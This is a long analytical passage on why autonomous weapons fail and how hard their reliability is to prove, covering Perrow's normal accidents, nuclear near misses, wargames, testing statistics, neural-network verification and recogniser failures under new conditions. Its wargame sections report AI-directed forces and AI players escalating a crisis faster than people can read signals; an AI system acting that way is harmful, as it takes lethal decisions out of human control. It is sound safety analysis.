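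The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre (2016) describes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked their water, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

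Each of these faults was ordinary and preventable. But engineers can't check every combination of parts, even if they can check every part. A machine with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million groups of three. A new safety device removes some dangers but adds another part that can interact with the rest.

Weapons can fail in the same way. Scharre reports that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, although the line's location was well known. He also reports that in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the operators reacted to a false missile track by bringing the battery to "ready", apparently unaware that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire.

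Armed forces also have a reason to make the coupling tighter. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that military advantage depends less on the amount of force than on the tempo, reliability and coherence with which an army can generate it. An army gains tempo partly by cutting out pauses, and people often catch errors during those pauses. According to Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, a warning of a missile launch over Korea today would probably pass through automated processing, the merging of data from several sensors, and networked command systems before it reached a person. Each layer saves time but gives an enemy another place to interfere.

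Perrow thought that working harder would reduce failures in such systems, but that for some of them this would not be enough, and people would have to "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them".

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces are a hard test for a pessimistic theory, because few organisations have stronger reasons to be careful and there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan examined the near misses and concluded that the forces had been less safe than that record suggested.

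Scharre describes several such incidents. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, led officers to believe that a Soviet attack was under way until early-warning radars showed that it wasn't. Sagan's side can point out that a tape meant to prepare crews for an attack caused the false alarm. An optimist can answer that the radars exposed the error, as they were meant to.

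The safe outcome of the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is harder to credit to good organisation. A new warning system reported five American missiles, and Soviet doctrine required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors. Petrov thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Petrov's willingness to depart from his instructions was the safeguard that worked, though nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Software would have rejected the warning for the same reason only if a programmer had anticipated the situation.

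### Organisations with good safety records

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their staff are highly trained, expect things to go wrong, and study near misses as seriously as disasters.

Aircraft carriers were among the first cases. Jets land in quick succession on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and bombs, and the crew changes constantly. Sailors drill continually, and even a junior sailor who spots a hazard can stop flight operations without asking a superior.

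Scharre's example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme of design, material and construction checks, begun after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines also changed in other ways over that time, so SUBSAFE can't be credited with all of the improvement, but the difference is large. Scharre doubts that anyone could impose the same rigour on every autonomous weapon in every country, and he notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

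The US Navy's Aegis community, the crews and engineers behind the combat system on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, is a more doubtful example of high reliability. Aegis crews can set and rehearse the rules for automatic fire before they need them, but both ships shot down aircraft that posed no threat, partly because of poor teamwork. A defender of the theory can reply that those crews lacked the habits it recommends. But if a community stops counting as highly reliable when it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory.

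Perrow's theory has a similar weakness. It predicts an accident eventually, so no number of safe years can refute it.

Neither theory gives an accident rate, and experts' estimates can differ widely. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

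Speed removes some of the conditions for reliability but not others. The sailor on the carrier can stop a landing because the approach lasts long enough for someone to see the hazard and give the signal. If a weapon fires every two seconds and its operator needs 20 seconds to recognise a mistake, it fires ten more shots before the operator can use the same authority to stop it. A second crew member's opinion would also come too late. Crews can still rehearse, restrict the weapon's settings and inspect the equipment before a fight, and review the recordings for near misses afterwards. A fast weapon's reliability therefore has to come mostly from preparation, which helps least in the unforeseen situations that worried Perrow.

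### How long a failure runs

Scharre accepts that some failures will happen and asks how much harm a weapon can do before someone corrects it. He calls this its damage potential. It grows with the destructiveness of each shot, the weapon's rate of fire, range and ammunition, and the time people need to notice the failure and act.

He compares four anti-radar weapons that use the same flawed seeker, which can mistake a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find anything else. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can strike only once. The third weapon is a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and needs an operator's approval for each shot. It might hit one wrong target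 before the operator stopped approving shots. The fourth is the same drone without an operator, which could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

On this account, a human who approves each shot can prevent a second unintended engagement even if they fail to prevent the first. The Patriot record supports this only in part. Crews regained control, and there was no mass fratricide. But a battery shot down the F/A-18 in early April even though the Army had put its Patriots on standby after the Tornado was hit.

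A simple formula gives a first estimate of the harm:

unintended engagements = systems sharing the flaw × wrongful engagements per system per minute × minutes until someone stops them

The total can't exceed the number of shots the systems carry between them. Suppose an operator mistakes a friendly lorry for an enemy launcher and sends one munition at it. He sees the result and stops, so the total is one. Then suppose 500 identical munitions are searching on their own, all with a software error that causes the same mistake. Each has a 2% chance per minute of finding a friendly lorry, so they will hit about 10 lorries in the first minute. If commanders take five minutes to understand the problem and call off the rest, the formula gives 500 × 0.02 × 5 = 50 lorries.

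The true expected number of strikes is 48, or 500 × (1 − 0.98^5), because each munition can strike only once. After 30 minutes it is about 227, and it could approach 500 if nobody can recall the munitions. Launching 50 at a time would cut each of these figures by 90%.

Human operators make mistakes too, but munitions that share software can all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 500 operators, judging independently, has a 1% chance of misidentifying a certain kind of lorry. On average five will get it wrong, and more than 15 almost never will. If there is instead a 1% chance that the software of all 500 munitions contains the error, the average is still five, but there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 500. Software with only a 0.5% chance of the error would make fewer mistakes than the operators on average, but would still carry a 1-in-200 risk of 500 mistakes. An army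 that could absorb five losses but not 500 might reasonably prefer the operators.

Scharre expects people to fail separately because they judge the same situation differently. He probably overstates this, since the Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software, and a false report can mislead a whole headquarters. Identical munitions also fail together only if they all meet the conditions that trigger their shared flaw. Still, a copied error leads to mass failure much more directly than a shared habit does.

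### When opposing machines interact

An army can study its own software but can't run it against the enemy's real software before a war. Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which opposing autonomous systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10% in minutes.

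US regulators traced the start of the 2010 flash crash to an automated program that made a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-frequency trading algorithms then reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices fell rapidly. Outside researchers disputed parts of this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes more cautiously that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

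Rival armies, like rival traders, hide their algorithms from each other and gain by reacting first and by feeding the other side false signals. But stock markets have regulators, who responded to the flash crash of May 2010 with measures that included circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. No regulator can halt a war, so each side would have to build in its own limits without knowing whether the enemy had done the same. Losses in war are also harder to reverse. The market regained most of its losses on the afternoon of the 2010 crash, but a government can't bring back a sunken ship and its crew.

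In other respects war is more forgiving than automated trading. Missiles take time to fly and launchers run out of them, so a runaway exchange between ships would probably be slower than one between trading programs. The comparison with trading works best for cyber attack and electronic warfare. The Japanese analyst Fukuda wrote in 2020 that defenders in these areas must let machines react on their own, because waiting for a person would cause a critical delay.

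### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the problem in a wargame reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The lead author, Yuna Wong, said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the question behind the game was whether a crisis can escalate at machine speed if countries make decisions at machine speed.

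In the game Fukuda recounts, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched. China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed submarine, which caused the first loss of life in the game. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, causing casualties, and the fleets withdrew. The game ended with the American side considering an attack on China's carriers.

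RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Fukuda's account supports the point about signals better than the one about speed. The Americans couldn't interpret the one-ship blockade, and the Chinese side may have seen attacks on unmanned craft as low-risk. The players who decided to sink the crewed submarine had concluded that China's behaviour was unacceptable, and nothing in the sequence of events required them to decide in seconds.

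RAND considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and much more likely when those roles are reversed. In the game, the United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China's moves.

Wong defended games by citing the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. Perrow's theory raises the same difficulty. A game can uncover a chain of events that planners had missed, but it can't measure how likely that chain is. If one game ends in escalation, similar crises might escalate almost every time or only one time in 20. The future machines in RAND's game were also imagined, so the result partly reflects what people in 2020 expected such machines to do.

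Repeated games with a comparison group can establish more. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* draws on crisis games that the think tank ran in 2023 as a randomised trial, assigning players at random to different versions of a crisis. Such a trial can show whether changing the scenario alters what players do, but not whether governments would do the same with real lives at stake.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) use AI players instead of human ones and put them in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes such players to escalate. Without knowing the cause, an analyst can't tell whether a real system would behave the same way.

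Games can also help planners choose precautions without determining how likely a disaster is. Breaking Defense reported on a tabletop game that CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for their own drones and unmanned vessels even if China rejected the protocols or broke them after agreeing.

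## How much testing and mathematical proof can show

Unlike wargames, tests let engineers estimate how often a weapon fails under particular conditions, by running it many times and counting the failures. But the rarer the failure, the more tests engineers need, and the failures that worry armed forces most are very rare.

### What a clean test record proves

If a weapon has a fixed chance p of attacking the wrong object in each trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the chances in another, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

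After such a run, testers want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the 95% upper limit, which they find by solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, the result supports a claim that it fails no more than 1 time in 100. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The weapon may fail much less often than these limits, but the trials can't show that. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so testers who see one failure need about 475 trials in total to support a claim of 1 in 100.

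An unreliable weapon can also pass a short test. If an army will accept one failure in 10,000 trials and the weapon's true failure rate is one in 1,000, it has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

Testers would need three million trials without a failure to support the one-in-a-million figure in the hypothetical Patriot calculation. That is about 73 times the number of sorties the coalition flew in 2003.

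The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that this arithmetic makes it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. For an aircraft's flight controls, engineers may want no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to support that claim, which would take one machine about 340,000 years.

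Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If two versions fail independently, each once in 10,000 runs, they fail together only once in 100 million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Showing that two versions fail independently would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

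RAND applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Repeated testing is harder for an interceptor missile, which can cost millions of dollars and, unlike a car, can't be reused.

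Not every weapon needs such a low failure rate. If an army expects to use a munition 100 times, a limit of 1 in 100 means at most one wrongful attack on average, and 300 trials can support that limit. The argument that testing is infeasible applies to systems that armies will use very often, or for which a single failure would be catastrophic.

### Why combat breaks the assumptions

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the case for fielding a system into claims, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. The 3/n formula applies only if this argument is sound, meaning that the test trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet. In war, they may not be, for several reasons.

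A system's error rate can be higher in battle than on the test range because conditions differ. Suppose a recogniser mislabels 0.1% of vehicles in clear air and 5% in smoke. On a range where 1% of trials involve smoke, its overall error rate is about 0.15%. In a battle where smoke surrounds 40% of the vehicles, the same software has an error rate of about 2.1%, or 14 times higher. A set of 300 range trials would include only about three in smoke, and the recogniser would have an 86% chance of labelling all three vehicles correctly.

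The enemy also chooses many of the inputs. A recogniser might fail on only one in a million possible views of a vehicle, so random trials would almost never reveal the fault. An enemy who discovers that view can present it every time, and the failure rate then approaches 100%. Testers can ask a skilled team to play the enemy and search for such inputs, which is a good way to find faults. But if the team finds nothing, testers can't estimate a failure rate from that, because the real enemy may search harder or have better luck.

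Trials are often less independent than they look. A drone might make 300 test flights and record 100 video frames on each, giving 30,000 pictures. If the recogniser gets one frame right, it will probably get the next one right too, since both show the same vehicle in the same light. Statisticians have a standard approximation for this:

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per group − 1) × correlation within a group)

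With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 frames provide about as much evidence as 594 independent trials. Even if the recogniser gets every frame right, the test supports an upper limit on its error rate of only about 1 in 200. Wrongly treating the frames as independent would give a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Software updates also weaken earlier evidence. When engineers change one part of a hand-written program, they can sometimes show that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a learned recogniser may shift all its weights slightly, so old results carry over only if someone can show that the behaviour they measured hasn't changed. Engineers can rerun the old tests, but each time they adjust the software to pass a familiar set of pictures, a pass becomes weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. If an army updates its software every month and can run only 1,000 new trials a month, the current version's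 own record can never support a failure rate limit below 3 in 1,000.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to assess how well they suit AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may keep a memory between sessions. The Pentagon launched one such capability, Agent Network, in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent with a memory may behave differently a week after its test even if nobody has altered its code. Each step also supplies the input for the next, so testers can't simply multiply the success rates of separate steps to get the overall rate. The review excludes the simpler recognisers that many weapons use, but its warning that test results go out of date also applies to them whenever the software or the battlefield changes.

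### Why most hostile labels can be wrong

The tank recogniser described earlier raised slightly more false flags than correct ones on a busy road, because most of the vehicles there were harmless. Hostile aircraft can be even rarer. Suppose an air-defence recogniser has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it labels 99% of hostile aircraft as hostile. Its false alarm rate is 1%, meaning that it gives the same label to 1% of everything else. It examines 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. On average, the results are:

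| | Labelled hostile | Labelled not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Not hostile | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

Only 9.9 of the 109.8 hostile labels are correct, or about 9%. An operator who fires at every track labeled hostile would hit about ten friendly or civilian aircraft for every enemy.

The recogniser is still useful, but it is dangerous to treat its "hostile" label as a decision to fire. The label raises the chance that a track is hostile from 0.1% to 9%. It also narrows 10,000 tracks to about 110, which a crew with enough time could check by other means.

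To make 90% of the hostile labels correct, engineers would have to cut the false alarms from 99.9 to about 1.1, or roughly 1 in 9,000 harmless aircraft. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 27,000 trials on harmless aircraft without a false alarm to show that the system meets that rate.

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. If they are, and the two sensors are equally accurate, requiring both to agree leaves about 9.8 correct labels and one false one, so 91% are correct. But if the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 50 false labels remain and only 16% are correct. Independence is hard to demonstrate, which is also Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs.

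### Proving a property of a neural network

Testing checks a system one input at a time. Formal verification uses a computer program to try to prove mathematically that the system meets a written specification for every input in a given range, even if that range contains infinitely many inputs.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It then scores "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives whichever of these five pieces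 of advice has the lowest score.

Engineers had checked such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them had gone well, the 3/n rule would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500,000 for encounters like those in the simulation. But a fault could still lie between the simulated points, because distances and angles vary continuously.

Each network has 300 internal nodes called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. For any fixed choice of which nodes output their total and which output zero, the whole network is a linear function. The simplex method, a long-established technique, can then determine whether any input satisfies a given set of inequalities. But 300 nodes with two states each have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

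A tiny network shows how a program can avoid checking every combination. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. One node computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each node can reach 1, so a rough calculation gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the limit. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second node gives zero and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node gives zero and the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

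Reluplex works on the same principle but is designed to split as few nodes as possible. It searches for an input that would violate the property, letting nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing them one by one. It splits a node into two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. The researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the nodes was enough to settle the rest. Finding a violating input gives engineers a concrete example of the fault, while showing that no such input exists proves the property.

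One property was that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours of computing. Checking another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four.

Reluplex also showed that one network could give advice inconsistent with the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy that engineers had already seen in simulation and planned to correct by retraining. In another case, 35 networks violated a property, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The fault was in the specification, which didn't allow for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice.

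Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues did not claim a complete guarantee against rounding errors. Their proofs also covered only properties of the advice. Proving that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision would require a model of how both aircraft move and how quickly they respond.

### How far proofs reach now

Verification tools have since become faster and can handle much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe an annual competition where researchers compare these tools. The organisers set 3,618 problems on 553 networks. These still include the collision-avoidance problems, which originally took from seconds to days to compute. Tools are now limited to 116 seconds for each.

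*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for the 2025 competition. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 cases and finding a violation in 1,082. It won again in 2026. As in the tiny example above, it calculates rough bounds on what a network can do and splits the problem where they are too loose.

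The largest network in both competitions has 138 million parameters, most of them weights. That is a large advance on 300 nodes, but a network's size is a poor guide to how much anyone has proved about it. For image recognisers, the property to be proved is usually that a label will not change if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker.

Ladner and colleagues include results for recognisers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. One sorts pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes and gets 85% of ordinary test pictures right. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% of the pictures that the correct label would survive any change of up to 2/255 (less than 1%) of the brightness range. Some of the other pictures may have been vulnerable to such a change, but the tool also ran out of time on 14% of the problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. For a similar network and changes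 of up to 8/255, ordinary accuracy was 58% and proven accuracy 35%. With pictures of 64 by 64 pixels and 200 classes, proven accuracy was 28%, even though the permitted change was only 1/255.

Other problems deal with camera movement, which is closer to what a drone experiences, but the permitted movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. A drone in a light wind moves far more than that between two frames.

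The verification programs can also be wrong. In the 2025 main track, under the strict rules, three tools produced 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A proof about a network on a laboratory computer may therefore need checking again for the processor inside a missile. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch faulty tools, and eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

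In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure how often a camera system misjudges its position in different situations, rather than trying to prove anything about individual pixels. They calculate a range for each error rate, and a program then works out the lowest chance of a safe run that is consistent with those ranges. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work.

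They then collect data in a new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there still lie within the old ranges. If the first calculation gives at least a 95% chance of a safe run, and the second gives a 90% probability that the ranges still apply, they can guarantee with 90% confidence that at least 95% of runs in the new environment will be safe. If the old range for one error rate was 2% to 5% and fog raises that rate to 8%, the confidence falls sharply. Engineers can widen the ranges to make them more likely to hold, but this usually lowers the guaranteed chance of a safe run.

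This method addresses distribution shift more openly than a proof that relies on an unstated assumption that the world hasn't changed. But Peper and colleagues tested it only on an artificial route-following task and on "mountain car", a simple computer exercise in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They also assumed that engineers know exactly how the vehicle moves and how its controller responds. An army would need data from the new environment, which it may not have before a battle, and the enemy could change that environment after the data was collected.

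### A lawful target has no definition in pixels

Engineers could state the collision-avoidance properties as inequalities because the networks took in distances, angles and speeds. For example, if the other aircraft is within a certain range and at a certain angle, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A camera-based recogniser takes in thousands or millions of pixel values. Developers use learned recognisers largely because nobody can write down which combinations of those values show a tank. It is harder still to specify which combinations show a tank that a commander may lawfully attack.

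Proofs about small changes in brightness avoid this problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled, but they can't establish what label other pictures should have. If a network mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, a verification program may be able to prove that the network will keep making the same mistake under every slight change in brightness. A proof that starts from a front view of the ambulance also doesn't cover a view from behind, half hidden by a wall.

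Some of the competition problems suggest a way to narrow the gap. One network generates road pictures containing a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tool then tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the request for every picture that the first network can generate within small ranges of its settings. This replaces thousands of pixel values with five settings, one of which is a distance that an engineer can understand. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate. Testing is needed to find out whether those include the muddy, damaged or camouflaged vehicles of a real war, and it has all the difficulties described above.

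Lawfulness also depends on facts that a picture may not contain, so recognising every object correctly would not always be enough to establish whether an attack is lawful. Of two identical lorries, one may be carrying shells and the other medicine. A soldier may have surrendered a minute before the picture was taken. Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive depends partly on the military advantage of the attack.

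Engineers can specify some requirements exactly, such as never releasing a munition outside given coordinates or after a given time. They can try to prove that the software obeys them, or add a runtime monitor to enforce them. This limits where and when a mistake can happen, but it doesn't help the system identify a lorry inside the permitted area more accurately.

### Whether simulation, staged testing and narrower use are enough

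Developers can supplement live trials and proofs with simulation, which lets them run millions of engagements, including some too dangerous or expensive to stage in reality. Simulation is good at finding faults, as the collision-avoidance case shows.

Simulation can also concentrate on the hardest cases. Suppose engineers know that a weapon can fail only when two aircraft cross on the radar, and that this happens in one engagement in 1,000. If the weapon passes 300 simulated crossings, its failure rate in crossings is at most about 1 in 100, so its overall failure rate is at most about 1 in 100,000. Supporting the same claim with random trials would take 300,000 runs without a failure. This method works only if engineers know which conditions can cause failure and how often they occur. The calculation would not cover a failure from an unexpected cause, of the kind Perrow predicted.

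The larger difficulty is that simulated trials measure failures in the simulator. Three million simulated runs without a failure might support a simulated failure rate below one in a million. The real rate could be higher by as much as the share of engagements in which the simulator shows a success but the real weapon would fail. Engineers can estimate that share by comparing simulated and real trials, but 300 comparisons without such a mismatch only show that it is probably below 1 in 100. The 3/n limit therefore applies to the number of comparisons, and running another million simulations doesn't remove it.

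Staged testing partly answers this objection. An air-defence battery can run new software on real air traffic for months while the software has no control over the missiles. If the software examines 10,000 harmless tracks a month for three months and labels none of them hostile, the result would support a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, slightly better than the 1 in 9,000 required in the base-rate example. The test is cheap and uses real radar returns. However, many of the tracks may come from the same scheduled flights, so the effective number of trials could be much smaller. Peacetime traffic also contains few damaged aircraft returning without a transponder, little jamming and probably no enemy missiles, so the test provides good evidence about false alarms on ordinary days but weak evidence about how the software would perform at the start of a war.

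Narrower conditions of use help in a different way, by reducing what testers have to show. The recogniser in the earlier example has 99% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate. If commanders keep most friendly and civilian traffic out of one area, it might process 100 tracks there, 10 of them hostile. It would then give about 9.9 correct hostile labels and 0.9 false ones, so 92% of its hostile labels would be correct instead of 9%, with no change to the software. Testers also have fewer kinds of aircraft, weather and terrain to cover, so their trials can resemble actual use more closely.

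This reply is the most convincing, but it depends on the commander being right about what is in the area. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack, but the aircraft that approached was an airliner. An enemy can also send decoys into the area or operate just outside it. A weapon restricted to tested conditions may also be unavailable when troops need it most.

Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents. The practices they reviewed can't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but if the methods mature, they could support narrower ones, such as that a system performs well within a defined mission. Because some of the evidence will come only from use, they think officials must keep revisiting the decision to field a system. They also want officials to set conditions under which test evidence expires and to assign responsibility for the remaining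 uncertainty. For a recogniser, those conditions might include a software update, a new enemy decoy or the first snowfall. Testers would then have to show that the old trials still apply or restart the count of trials from zero.

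## Laboratory tests of learned recognition and decision-making

In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a target recogniser that had failed badly on new data. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but that its confidence was 90%.

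The account gives no sample size. The sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles had all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change mattered most. Researchers have since published tests on radar, infrared and aerial images that separate some of these causes.

### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested a recogniser on MSTAR, a US collection of synthetic aperture radar images from the 1990s that is the usual benchmark and shows ten military vehicles. This kind of radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The recogniser labelled 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained the recogniser again. It still labelled 73.3% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from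 guessing. The ground alone is therefore enough to label most of the images correctly, though this doesn't prove that a recogniser trained on whole images relies on it.

A second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, used a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle models, with training images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The recogniser got 96.8% right on fresh images from those scenes but only 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya hid most of the background in both training and testing, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had caused some of the errors, but hiding it recovered only eight of the 74 percentage points lost, so most of the loss must have another cause. A different network, already trained on about 180,000 radar images, got only 16.8% right on the new scenes.

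Shaya also tested the viewing angle separately, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy was 83% to 89% for recognisers trained and tested at the same angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The last figure is close to Simpson's 25%, probably by coincidence, since the targets and sensors were different. Still, Shaya's test shows that a change of angle alone can cause a fall of that size.

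Adding training images of some vehicle models can make errors on others more likely. In another test, 30 models had training images at the test angle, while the other ten had them only at an angle 45 degrees away. The recogniser correctly identified 9% of the images of those ten, compared with 22.4% when no model had training images at the test angle. It misidentified 89.5% of them as one of the 30. If an army collected overhead images of enemy launchers but not of civilian lorries, its recogniser might become more likely to mistake a lorry for a launcher.

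Detectors can also do worse at distances they weren't trained on. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on US Army thermal videos of four vehicles in a desert, 1 to 2.5 kilometres away. Its mean average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding and correctly labelling objects and penalises false detections, was 99.6 at those distances and 37.7 at 3 kilometres. The first score is probably inflated, because the dataset has only one video for each combination of vehicle, distance and time of day, so the test frames came from the same videos as the training frames. At 3 kilometres, the detector scored highest on a T-72 tank (62) and lowest on a civilian pickup (16).

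Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained an infrared vehicle detector on three collections of drone images and tested it on two others. Under a stricter version of the same measure, it scored 63.3 on new images from the training collections, 50.8 on a similar collection and 25.6 on one taken from much lower altitude. Because some collections are harder than others, a fairer way to estimate the effect of unfamiliarity is to add real infrared images from each new collection to the training data. Doing so raised the scores on the new collections to 67.5 and 52.3, so by this comparison unfamiliarity had lowered them by about 17 and 27 points.

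An army may not have infrared images of a future battlefield, so Eker and colleagues also tried converting ordinary colour photographs of the new scenes into artificial infrared ones. Training on the best mixtures of images produced scores of 62.4 and 41.6, recovering 60% to 70% of the loss. One conversion method sometimes moved the vehicles, so the labels no longer matched the pictures, and it lowered both scores by 4.5 points.

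Accuracy also falls when the geography changes. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that existing collections of aerial images can't show which difference between places is responsible. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found a similar problem in newer detectors that search for whatever object a user names. They performed reasonably well on tidy aerial pictures but much worse on satellite images with objects of widely varying sizes.

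### Confidence under unfamiliar conditions

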